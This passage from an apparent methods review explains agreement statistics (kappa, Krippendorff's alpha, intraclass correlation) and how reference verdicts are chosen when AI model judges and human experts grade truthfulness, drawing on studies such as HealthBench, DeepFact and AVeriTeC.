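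Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, but the low figure reflects real disagreement about which answers are wrong. Of the nine answers that at least one grader failed, both failed only one. That is poor agreement for an evaluator who needs to identify the wrong answers, but it doesn't matter to someone who only needs the overall accuracy, which both graders put at 95%. Gwet's AC1, an alternative coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently, would be 0.91 here. It avoids the paradox, but such a high value obscures the graders' disagreement over errors.

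Kappa also depends on the batch of answers being graded, which is a bigger problem for comparisons. Suppose a model judge passes 95% of true answers and fails 80% of false ones. If half the answers are true, the judge gives the right verdict 87.5% of the time, and its kappa with a perfect reference is 0.75. If 95% of the answers are true, the judge is right 94% of the time, but its kappa falls to 0.55, even though its error rates on true and false answers haven't changed. So when two judges have different kappas on different test sets, the difference may come entirely from the test sets.

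*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) recommends publishing accuracy and kappa together, along with the table of counts behind them. In one of its examples, ten of 100 outputs meet a criterion, and a judge finds five of them with no false alarms. Its accuracy is 95% and its kappa is 0.64. A judge that never found the criterion met would still be 90% accurate, but its kappa would be 0.

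### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Weighted kappa accounts for how far apart two labels are. The researcher assigns each pair of labels a weight, and the coefficient is 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to that expected by chance. A two-step disagreement counts twice as much as a one-step disagreement with linear weights, and four times as much with quadratic weights.

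For example, suppose two graders each label 40 of 100 answers "true", 20 "half true" and 40 "false", and they disagree on 20 answers. Ordinary kappa is 0.69 whichever labels the disagreements involve. If all 20 are between neighbouring labels, weighted kappa is 0.79 with linear weights and 0.88 with quadratic weights. If all 20 are between "true" and "false", it is 0.58 with linear weights and 0.50 with quadratic weights. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state the weights. Both sets of weights also treat the steps between labels as equal, which is justified for few truthfulness scales.

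Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average difference between verdicts that different graders gave to the same output. *D*ₑ is the average difference between two verdicts drawn at random from all the graders' verdicts. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two people label ten items 0 or 1 and disagree on four, so *D*ₒ is 0.4. Their 20 verdicts include 14 zeros and six ones, and two drawn at random differ 44.2% of the time, so *D*ₑ is 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.095, even though they agree on 60% of the items.

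Alpha works with any number of graders and with outputs that some of them skipped. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) proposes it as the standard measure for this kind of work. Alpha has several versions, which measure the difference between two labels in different ways. For unordered labels, any two different labels are equally far apart. For ordered labels, the difference depends on how many verdicts lie between the two labels in the ranking. For equal-interval scales, it is the squared numerical gap. Krippendorff calculates all three for the same small set of ratings and gets 0.743 for unordered labels, 0.815 for ordered labels and 0.849 for equal intervals.

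The gap was larger in the May study by Lenz, which reported an alpha of 0.639 for ordered labels. Alpha for unordered labels, calculated from the published totals, would be only about 0.41. In about half of the claims on which graders disagreed, their labels were only one step apart, and the ordered version penalises those disagreements less.

In the ordered version, the distances between labels depend on how often graders use each label. "True" was by far the most common verdict in the May study, while "Mostly True" and "Misleading" were both fairly rare. Krippendorff's formula therefore counted a disagreement between "True" and "Mostly True" about five times as much as one between "Mostly True" and "Misleading", although most readers would probably consider the second disagreement more serious.

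Alpha and kappa also estimate chance agreement differently. Kappa uses each grader's own mix of verdicts, while alpha pools them. When two graders use the labels in different proportions, pooling raises the estimate of chance agreement, so alpha is lower. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, alpha for unordered labels is about 0.30, compared with a kappa of 0.34.

Alpha also depends on which claims are graded. In the August version, Jordanov and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. Of the 451 claims where every model answered 9 or 10, the panel split on 36%, compared with 63% of all claims, and verdicts were two or more steps apart on 3%, compared with 23%. Yet alpha was slightly lower for the high-confidence claims, at 0.73 compared with 0.77. This is probably because their verdicts varied less, so less disagreement would be expected by chance.

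### Correlation and differences in severity

Researchers often report the correlation between a model judge's scores and a person's. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so adding or subtracting the same amount from all of one grader's scores doesn't change it. Suppose one grader scores five answers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, and a stricter grader gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The correlation is a perfect 1, but if the pass mark is 6, the first grader passes three answers and the second passes one.

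In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 model judges scored 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, even though the most and least severe judges were 219 points apart. Essay quality is not truthfulness, but correlation would also miss a constant difference in truthfulness scores.

The intraclass correlation can detect a difference like this, provided it is the version for absolute agreement. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, treat each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the output, an effect of the grader and random error. The coefficient for a single grader estimates the share of the variation that comes from the outputs:

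ICC = output variance / (output variance + grader variance + error variance)

For the five answers above, it is 0.56. The example has no random error, so the whole shortfall from 1 comes from the two-point gap between the graders. Li and colleagues also give a formula for the reliability of the graders' average score, which would be 0.71 here. Papers need to state which figure they report, because averaging over a large panel can make the average's reliability high even when individual graders differ a lot.

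The intraclass correlation, too, depends on which answers are in the batch. If the first grader scored five answers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and the second scored them 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, the graders would still differ by two points on each answer, but the single-grader coefficient would rise to 0.83 because the answers vary more.

When there are only two verdicts, such as pass and fail, Rao and Callison-Burch show that Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all the same number. A paper that reports all five therefore gives no more evidence than if it reported one. Kappa equals that number if both graders pass the same share of outputs and is closer to zero otherwise, but the difference is often too small to notice. In one of their examples, a person passes 50% of outputs and a judge passes 60%, yet kappa is 0.400 and the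 other coefficients are 0.408. Comparing the pass rates directly is a much better way to check whether one grader is stricter than the other.

Comparing two coefficients can still help explain why graders disagree. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports both alpha and a rank correlation for three model judges. If the judges had differed only in severity, the rank correlations would have been high and the alphas lower. The two coefficients were nearly identical, and alpha was as low as 0.42 on one metric, so the judges must have disagreed about which outputs were better.

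### Unverifiable claims and refusals

When a grader can't verify a claim, or a model judge refuses to assess it, the researcher calculating the coefficient can drop the output, count it as a fail or treat "cannot assess" as a third label. Rao and Callison-Burch work through an example with 100 outputs, in which a person and a model judge each answer "cannot assess" 20 times.

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Agreement | Kappa |
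|---|---|---|
| Drop any output where either grader used it | 71% | 0.42 |
| Count it as a fail | 70% | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a third label | 60% | 0.37 |

Dropping the outputs that either grader declined to judge gives the highest agreement figures here, but those figures cover only the 70 outputs that both graders judged, which may well be the easier ones. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on model judges and found that researchers almost never reported their handling of unjudged outputs as a deliberate choice.

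Jordanov and colleagues gave their models no way to abstain because they wanted to compare the models' judgements, not how often each model abstained. Claude Fable 5 still failed to return a valid verdict on 145 of the 1,000 claims. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, supplied verdicts for all but three of these. The results list those verdicts under Claude Fable 5, so about one in seven of the verdicts listed there came from Claude Opus 4.8.

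### What agreement cannot show

When one model labels a claim "True" and another labels it "False", at least one of them is wrong, but no agreement coefficient can identify which. If each claim has exactly one correct label, the verdicts do set an upper limit on average accuracy. In the May study, one set-up disagreed with the other four on 224 claims, so at least one verdict on each was wrong. At least two were wrong on each of the 316 claims where exactly three set-ups agreed, and at least three on each of the 132 claims with no majority. In total, at least 1,252 of the 5,000 verdicts were wrong, so average accuracy was at most 75%.

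There is no matching lower limit, because all five set-ups could be wrong about a claim on which they agree. The upper limit is also uncertain, because the May prompt didn't define "Mostly True" or "Misleading", and some claims could reasonably get either label.

Graders can also agree and still be wrong, because they can share the same mistakes. Models can have training data and blind spots in common, and some are variants of one another. In the May study, the two graders that agreed most were Gemini 3 Pro with search and Gemini 3 Pro without it. Because they use the same underlying model, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which compared 42 model judges with four groups of human graders, argues that consensus among models should not be mistaken for agreement with people.

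An agreement coefficient also doesn't show the direction of the errors. Kappa and the correlations stay the same if the two graders swap places, so they can't distinguish a judge that passes false answers from one that fails true answers. The first judge would raise a published accuracy figure, and the second would lower it.

A single coefficient also gives little information about whether the verdict scale works. Of the 328 claims on which the May panel was unanimous, 204 were "True", 120 were "False", four were "Misleading" and none were "Mostly True". This may mean the middle labels were too vague to use consistently. But part of the reason is that Gemini 3 Pro gave "Mostly True" to only 3% of claims, so the panel could have agreed on that label for about 30 claims at most.

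Defining the labels did not remove the pattern. In the August version, when at least three of the five models chose "True", all five did so 54% of the time, compared with 5% for "Mostly True". Jordanov and colleagues suggest that claims with a clear answer are easier to judge, or that models set the boundaries between labels differently. Discouraging the middle labels could probably raise the coefficient, but the verdicts would then no longer distinguish a claim with a minor omission from a fully accurate one.

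### How high should agreement be?

The usual cut-offs for alpha are 0.80 for reliable data and 0.67 for data that support only tentative conclusions. By that rule, the May study's alpha of 0.639 is too low even for tentative conclusions, and the 0.77 from August supports only tentative ones.

*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the 0.80 figure to a 1980 comment by Krippendorff about content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and other media. Krippendorff observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended not to be statistically significant when the coding had a reliability below 0.8. In an influential 1996 paper, Carletta applied the rule to kappa-like measures in computational linguistics, assuming they were similar enough for it to apply.

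In 1977, the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed a more lenient scale for kappa, which labels values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement. They admitted that their divisions were arbitrary. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this scale to describe a kappa of 0.76 between a model judge and human annotators as substantial. Under Krippendorff's rule, the same value would support only tentative conclusions.

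The choice of coefficient can also affect whether a set of verdicts passes. In Krippendorff's example, alpha is below 0.80 if the labels are treated as unordered and above it if they are treated as ordered. Sampling adds further uncertainty, which is easy to underestimate when the outputs are related. Lenz gave a margin of about three percentage points either side of its 67%, but acknowledged that users often submit several related claims at once, so the true margin is probably wider.

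Reidsma and Carletta's main objection is that a cut-off for kappa ignores the pattern of disagreement. They simulated people labelling data to train and test a classifier. When the labelling errors were random, the classifier performed well even at low values of kappa. When the people overused one label, the classifier learned to overuse it too, and the test results overstated its true performance, sometimes even when kappa was above 0.8.

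The same objection applies to accuracy figures. Suppose one grader passes 80% of a model's answers and a second passes 76%, all of which the first grader also passes. Kappa is 0.88, well above the cut-off, but the second grader's accuracy figure is four points lower. If each grader judged only one of two models that are three points apart, that difference could reverse their order. Conversely, the two graders described earlier, who each pass 80 of the same 100 answers but disagree on 40, produce identical accuracy figures despite a kappa of −0.25.

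## How consistent are expert and automated graders, and whose verdict can serve as the reference?

In two large studies, people who applied the same rubric to the same items gave the same verdict 70% to 80% of the time. This makes a grader's errors hard to measure, because the evaluator needs a reference verdict to treat as right, and the people who would normally supply it often disagree.

### Fact-check annotators and physicians

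*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) presents a dataset of 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. The claims came from people, not AI systems. Annotators working for the data company Appen gathered evidence online and labelled each claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

To measure agreement, the researchers had a second set of annotators repeat the work on 100 claims, and they report a Randolph's kappa of 0.619. This version of kappa assumes that graders choosing at random would use all four labels equally often and so agree 25% of the time. A kappa of 0.619 therefore means the annotators agreed on about 71% of the claims. But more than half of the claims in the dataset were "refuted", and Fleiss' kappa, which accounts for how often each label is used, is only 0.503 for the same verdicts.

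Both figures are probably inflated. The annotators worked from the original fact-checking articles, so they could see what a professional had concluded. The researchers also removed the most contested claims. If the first two annotators gave different verdicts, new annotators repeated the work, and the claim was kept only if their verdicts matched. About 27% of the remaining claims had needed this second attempt.

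Physicians grading AI answers show a similar level of agreement. In HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025, physicians decided whether AI answers to health questions met criteria on matters such as hedging and emergency referrals. Many of these criteria concern good practice as much as truth. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of the verdicts, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case was one answer judged on one criterion, usually by two physicians.

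The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They passed answers 77% of the time, which makes chance agreement about 65% and kappa only about 0.37. HealthBench reports lower agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%, so it must have calculated agreement differently.

Differences in strictness between physicians explain very little of their disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to the physician, 15.8% to the criterion and 81.8% to the individual case. Their model has no term for the answer itself, so the 81.8% includes real differences in quality between answers as well as disagreement. The disagreement rate gives a rough way to separate the two. If two verdicts on the same case differ 22.5% of the time, disagreement accounts for about 60% of all the variation, and differences in strictness explain only about 4% of that disagreement. Removing the votes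 of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

Graders disagreed more often when a question was incomplete or unclear than when the medicine itself was uncertain. A separate group of physicians had tagged some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded. They disagreed on 13.4% where the medicine was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. Evaluators could therefore reduce disagreement by writing questions that supply the missing details, but probably only slightly, since the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

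### Model judges against people

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human graders on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items. GPT-4o did best overall, with an average kappa of 0.28 on datasets with categories and an average rank correlation of 0.50 on datasets with graded scores.

Agreement varied widely across the datasets behind these averages. On QAGS, where the task is to decide whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.72 with the human verdicts. Individual people reached 0.74 with the group's combined verdict, so GPT-4o agreed with humans about as well as a typical person did. On a dataset about medical safety, its kappa was 0.01. Part of the problem was that many models gave explanations instead of verdicts, and the researchers replaced unusable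 responses with random ones.

On the graded datasets, all the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. They also agreed more with people about human-written text than about AI-written text, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to use them to grade AI outputs. The datasets differ in other ways too, so expertise and authorship may not be the causes.

The models in that study date from 2024. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested a panel of five newer judges in October 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. On a sample of HealthBench cases, the panel's majority verdict had a macro F1 of 0.681 against the physicians' majority verdict. Macro F1 is the average of the F-scores for "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 in HealthBench's own test, and physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against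 one another, depending on the theme.

So the newer judges showed no advantage on this task. That may be because Han and Kim ran them at or near their lowest reasoning settings. The two tests also didn't use the same cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas argue that GPT-4.1's score mostly reflects disagreement among the physicians rather than a weakness in the model. Disagreement certainly limits the score, but probably doesn't fully explain it. Han and Kim dropped the cases on which physicians had tied, nearly a fifth of their sample, and the panel still scored only 0.681 on the rest. Some of the remaining reference verdicts may be mistakes that two physicians happened to share.

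Other errors are closer to clerical slips. One HealthBench criterion passes an answer only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer failed this criterion, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation.

### The same judge on repeated runs

Some of the disagreement between judges arises because each judge gives different verdicts when it grades the same item again. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open-weight models judge three times, with the same prompt and settings, whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. Krippendorff's alpha between a model's own runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When the task was to pick the better of two chatbot conversations,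 even Qwen 3's alpha was only 0.56, and it gave the same verdict all three times in just 61% of cases.

The newer judges mostly vary less between runs. Han and Kim also ran part of their sample three times and compared the runs in pairs. On HealthBench, which has only two possible verdicts, the share of pairs that differed ranged from zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 8.6% for GPT-6 Luna. On SummEval, which has news summaries scored from 1 to 5, it ranged from 2.2% to 24.6% for the same two models. The two ranges aren't directly comparable because the scales have different numbers of labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an advantage because it ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output.

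Removing the randomness doesn't make a judge more accurate, though. Haldar and Hockenmaier calculated each model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries.

| Judge | Average single run | Majority of three runs | Randomness switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

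With randomness turned off, Llama 3.1 would give the same verdicts on every run but still be wrong about 40% of the time. Taking the majority verdict from three runs worked best for every model, but it added only one to three points.

Human graders are also inconsistent with themselves, although evaluators seldom check. No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reviewed the same breast biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of the borderline cases. If physicians are similarly inconsistent when they grade chatbot answers, a fair amount of the disagreement between them is noise that no rubric would remove.

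### Labelling from scratch and auditing disputes

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured how often experts are wrong by hiding claims with known answers among the ones the experts were checking. Agreement figures don't show this error rate.

The claims came from "deep research" reports, long AI-written surveys of the scientific literature. The experts were doctoral students in fields such as control theory, public health and education, and each had published a first-author paper in the relevant area. They wrote the research questions and chose the reports they felt most confident checking. They then labelled sentences as "supported", "inconclusive" or "contradictory". A sentence counted as unsupported if any part of it was. The experts knew that the batches contained hidden tests and that they had to pass them to be paid in full.

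Of the 621 claims, 143 were hidden tests. For 120 of these, the researchers planted an error in a real sentence from a report and checked by hand that the change had made the sentence wrong. In one sentence, they swapped the findings of two cited papers. In another, they turned a trait that was "among the factors" behind better listening scores into the "primary factor". The other 23 were narrow claims with an explicit citation. A model checked that the cited source supported each claim, and a person then confirmed it.

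This method avoids much of the usual difficulty of establishing truth, because confirming that a change introduced an error is far easier than verifying a claim from nothing. About a month after the main work, the researchers showed the experts the hidden tests and explained how they had made them. The experts agreed with 99.3% of the labels.

Working alone, the experts got 87 of the 143 hidden tests right, or 60.8%. Since 120 of the tests contained planted errors, a grader who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The experts missed between 33 and 56 of the planted errors, depending on how many of their correct verdicts were on the other 23 tests. The 60.8% mostly measures how often experts overlook errors. It doesn't show their accuracy on an ordinary report, since only 27% of the claims without planted errors were unsupported.

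The researchers then had AI agents challenge the experts' verdicts, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score. An agent checked every claim, and wherever it disagreed with the current verdict, it had to supply evidence and a written rationale. The expert compared the agent's case with the case for the current verdict, and changed the verdict only if the agent's was stronger. The experts knew that the agent could be wrong, but not how good it was. The researchers scored the agent only after the verdicts had been updated.

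| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Accuracy on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling from scratch | none | 621 | 60.8% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 80.4% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | about 86% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 90.9% |

DeepFact-Eval is the researchers' own fact-checking agent. The three audits together took about a third of the experts' time, because the number of disputes shrank and the experts already knew the material. Auditing only some disputes would have saved more time. When the researchers replayed the process with a random 75% of disputes audited in each round, accuracy still reached 89.5%, and with 25% it reached 76.2%.

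The experts weren't just copying the agents. In the first audit, the agent alone was right on about 73% of the hidden tests, compared with 80% for the audited verdicts. Experts adopted the agent's verdict four times out of five when only the agent had been right, and kept their own slightly more often than that when only they had been right. Both had been wrong on 11% of the tests, and the audit corrected none of these errors, because an audit that starts from disagreement can't find errors the expert and the agent share.

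Huang and colleagues had no comparison group of experts who rechecked the claims without an agent, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time. Still, a rise of 30 points is large, and it fits with their results on ExpertQA, an older dataset of AI answers graded by specialists. DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from the specialists' labels on 90 of the 200 sentences tested. Other experts re-examined 30 of the disputed sentences without seeing either verdict and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. These experts could also use AI tools, which may have biased them towards its verdicts.

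### When a rubric permits more than one verdict

Graders sometimes disagree even though none of them has made a mistake. Huang and colleagues found a claim in another dataset that Lawson "was first established in 1975". That is true of the Japanese company, but the brand goes back to an American dairy store in 1939. Unless the rubric specifies which reading to use, both "true" and "false" are reasonable.

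Rating indeterminacy, as Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call it in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, differs from ordinary disagreement because a single grader may think several verdicts are right. Most rubrics hide this by making the grader choose one (forced choice). The alternative is to ask graders to select all the verdicts that could reasonably apply.

Suppose 100 graders assess the Lawson claim. Fifty think that only "true" is reasonable, 20 think that only "false" is, and 30 would accept either. If they can select all that apply, 80 will include "true" and 50 will include "false". If they have to choose one, the same views can produce different results: 65 to 35 in favour of "true" if the 30 split evenly, 80 to 20 if they all give the claim the benefit of the doubt, and 50 to 50 if they all choose "false" out of caution.

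The forced-choice totals also can't be converted back into the graders' original views. A 65 to 35 split could equally come from 100 graders who each thought only one verdict was possible. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people rate, those views can be recovered only if the rubric tells graders what to do when more than one verdict fits.

An evaluator who selects a model judge by its agreement with people's forced choices can pick the wrong one. A judge may rate the same verdicts as reasonable as people do but lean the opposite way in doubtful cases, so its forced choices will look like errors. Another judge may match people's forced choices but rate borderline cases quite differently.

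To see how much this matters, the researchers tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including factual consistency, fluency and toxicity. They collected both kinds of rating from each model ten times per item. They then chose the best judge by various measures of agreement with people and checked how well it filtered out bad outputs and estimated how common they were.

On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best forced-choice agreement, but its filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than those of Mistral Small, the best judge. Mistral Small had ranked seventh out of eight under forced choice. On a task of estimating how many summaries were fluent, choosing a judge by one forced-choice measure added 28 percentage points to the error. But on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, choosing by a forced-choice measure led to the right judge.

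The study's main weakness is that the existing datasets contained only forced choices, and nobody asked people to select all that apply. The researchers therefore had to assume how often someone who chose one label would also have accepted the other, and they tried a range of values based on the models' behaviour. The results show how much harm forced choice could do, but real graders may accept both labels more or less often than the simulated ones.

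The recommended fix takes little effort, so it is worth adopting anyway. A rubric can include a defined label for cases where two verdicts fit, or an instruction such as "judge the most common reading". If an evaluator already has a large set of forced-choice ratings, it also helps to collect both forced-choice and all-that-apply ratings on a small sample. In the simulations, 100 of these paired ratings were enough to choose judges almost as well as with a complete set of all-that-apply ratings.

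### Clarifying a rubric without human labels

If unclear rubrics cause disagreement, model judges might be able to find and fix the unclear parts without human help. Han and Kim tested this. They split each rubric into clauses, found the clauses on which their five judges disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. The procedure never used human verdicts. As a control, they had the same model rewrite an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest.

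On SummEval, which covers factual consistency along with coherence, fluency and relevance, rewriting the contested clauses raised alpha among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the random clauses left it almost unchanged, at 0.572, so the procedure found the places where the judges read the rubric differently.

But the judges did not agree more closely with the experts. Their rank correlation with expert scores was 0.501 under the original rubric and 0.494 under the clarified one, a difference well within the margin of error. On HealthBench and on USR, a dataset of chatbot conversations, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria the researchers had set in advance. The HealthBench test was weak because the rewritten clauses applied to only 15% of the cases.

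This is probably because a model that rewrites a clause with two readings has to pick one without knowing which one the human graders had in mind. All the judges may then adopt the wrong reading. Agreement with people was slightly higher on all three datasets when the *random* clauses had been rewritten, although these differences could be due to chance. Han and Kim sensibly suggest using the judges' disagreements to locate ambiguous clauses, then consulting a few human verdicts or the original instructions to settle what those clauses mean.

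### Choosing the reference verdict

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* that the choice of reference should depend on whether there is an objectively correct verdict, and on whether all errors are equally harmful or errors on obvious cases are worse than errors on borderline ones. If there is a correct verdict and all errors are equally harmful, evaluators should score against the truth wherever they can establish it. Many factual claims have a correct verdict, but labels such as "misleading" and "somewhat problematic" leave more room for legitimate disagreement.

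Majority vote is the usual reference because it evens out random errors, but it hides narrow splits. Suppose graders divide 60 to 40 on every answer. A model judge that always matches the majority scores 100% against the majority vote, but only 60% against a grader picked at random. For subjective verdicts, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the judge against each grader separately and averaging the results.

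Majority voting is a fair way to score a judge on a question of fact only if the majority is right. In that case the 40% are wrong, and the judge shouldn't lose marks for disagreeing with them. But Resnick and colleagues prove that no panel of a fixed size is guaranteed to give the same score as the truth would. A panel of three can even rank two classifiers in the wrong order when a single grader would have ranked them correctly.

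The biggest danger is that a judge shares the reference's mistakes. If the reference verdicts are 90% accurate, a perfect judge will agree with them 90% of the time. A judge that is only 80% accurate will also agree 90% of the time if it repeats all of the reference's mistakes and adds an equal number of its own, so the two judges can't be distinguished by agreement rate. Majority voting also needs more graders than many datasets have. In HealthBench, 94% of cases had exactly two graders, so every disagreement in those cases was a tie.

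Adjudication deals with ties by having graders reconsider or asking someone else to decide. This can increase agreement. Haldar and Hockenmaier note that kappa among the experts who originally graded SummEval rose from 0.413 in the first round to 0.713 in the second. But agreement reached this way may just be deference. In a pilot for DeepFact, annotators whose specialty was slightly off the topic often went along with the first annotator's verdict.

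Adjudicators are less likely to defer to a verdict's source if they don't know what it is. Huang and colleagues showed experts the two rationales for each of 17 disputed labels from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, without revealing which was the official one. The experts couldn't settle seven of the 17. Adjudicators therefore need the option of leaving a verdict unresolved, or the reference will contain guesses recorded as settled verdicts.

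**Expert audit** has the best evidence behind it, because Huang and colleagues tested it against known answers. But it favours the agent that challenges the benchmark's verdicts. That agent disputes only the verdicts that differ from its own, so an audit can raise its score but never lower it. DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark with GPT-4.1, compared with 69.1% for the best rival, but it had been the challenger in two of the three audits that shaped the benchmark.

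Results on the hidden tests rebut much of this objection. No agent could change the tests' labels, and accuracy on them rose in every round, so the accepted revisions must have been improvements on the whole. Huang and colleagues also plan to have experts re-audit the benchmark whenever updates change more than 5% of its verdicts. Evaluators could also audit a random sample of *undisputed* verdicts, which would catch some of the errors that experts and agents share.

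**A distribution of verdicts** records how many graders gave each label instead of selecting a single verdict. Borgohain and Mariathas favour this because it distinguishes a model that is plainly wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. The objection is that votes aren't evidence of truth. If seven out of ten experts overlook a planted error, the distribution will record the claim as 70% supported. And with only two graders per case, each label's share can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

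Distributions of graders' verdicts still help an evaluator decide which verdicts to trust. The evaluator can report a judge's results separately for clear and contested answers, and avoid counting every disagreement with a narrow majority as an error. For "misleading" and similar labels, the distribution is probably the best reference available, especially if graders can select more than one verdict.

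For claims that published evidence can settle, an expert audit with hidden tests is the better choice. The hidden tests also provide an estimate of how often the reference is wrong, which majority votes and distributions can't. In DeepFact, 13 of the 143 hidden tests still had the wrong verdict after three audits. Anyone who treated those 13 verdicts as the truth would mark down a model judge for giving the correct ones.

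## Do verdicts change when the scale or the rubric changes?

A grader who scores an answer 4 out of 5 won't necessarily score it 8 out of 10, so anyone who compares scores from different scales has to assume how one scale maps to the other. Researchers have tested whether verdicts change by giving graders the same items with a different scale or rubric.

### Crowd workers on three scales

Roitero and colleagues ran one of these tests on statements by politicians rather than AI outputs. They used 180 statements, 120 of them checked by PolitiFact and 60 by the fact-checking unit of the Australian broadcaster ABC. Ten crowd workers rated each statement on a three-level scale, another ten on a six-level scale and another ten on a scale from 0 to 100.

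Agreement among the workers was low on every scale, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.066 and 0.131 for every combination of scale and dataset. On the finest scale, which had 101 levels, 22% of workers failed the quality checks, compared with 12% on the three-level scale. Workers also often used the 101 levels as if there were only three, with 23% of their scores being exactly 0, 50 or 100.

To compare the scales, Roitero and colleagues averaged the ten ratings of each statement and correlated the averages. The correlations were about 0.55 to 0.6 for the PolitiFact statements and 0.35 to 0.5 for the ABC statements. The researchers take these low values as a sign that people judge the same statement differently on different scales.

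That conclusion is doubtful, because each worker used only one scale. Averages of ten noisy ratings would differ between two groups of workers even if both groups used the same scale. If alpha (α) is treated as the reliability of one worker's rating, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average over *k* workers:

reliability of the average = *k*α / (1 + (*k* − 1)α)

For ten workers and the alphas in this study, the result is between 0.41 and 0.60. That is roughly the correlation to expect between two groups of ten workers using the same scale, and it is close to the correlations between different scales. Noise among the workers could therefore be enough to explain the low correlations.

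The evidence is better that the overall level of the ratings differed between scales. The statements' average ratings leaned towards "false" on the three-level scale and towards "true" on the other two. About 200 workers used each scale, so chance differences between the groups are a less likely explanation. Converting the three-level averages proportionally to either of the other scales would make the politicians look less truthful than the ratings collected on that scale did.

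The crowd's ratings matched the experts' verdicts more clearly once the researchers merged some of PolitiFact's six labels. With all six, the crowd's averages for neighbouring labels never differed significantly, and workers seemed unable to tell "pants on fire" from "false". With two groups, the averages differed significantly on every scale. With three, the averages for the top and bottom groups clearly differed, but only a third of the comparisons with the middle group were significant.

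Merging didn't change any ratings, but it put 40 or 60 statements in each group instead of 20 and moved the groups further apart. Both changes make a difference between groups easier to detect. Merging makes sense if the goal is only to separate true from false, but it can't recover the finer distinctions that the workers failed to make.

Soprano and colleagues had new workers rate the same statements on seven dimensions of truthfulness, using a five-level scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". Alpha was even lower, between 0.02 and 0.08, though the new workers and scale may be part of the reason. Workers took 85 seconds on average to find a source and rate overall truthfulness, and less than ten seconds to rate each of the other dimensions.

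The ratings may therefore reflect a general impression more than seven separate checks. For the PolitiFact statements, average correctness and average overall truthfulness had a correlation of 0.86. With alphas this low, averages from two separate groups of ten workers should correlate at 0.47 at most. The same workers gave both ratings, so they probably carried their mistakes over from one to the other. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a thesis that includes this work, argues that separate dimensions make verdicts easier to interpret. That is plausible, but evaluators would need much more reliable ratings before treating the dimensions as separate measurements.

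### Model judges on three numeric ranges

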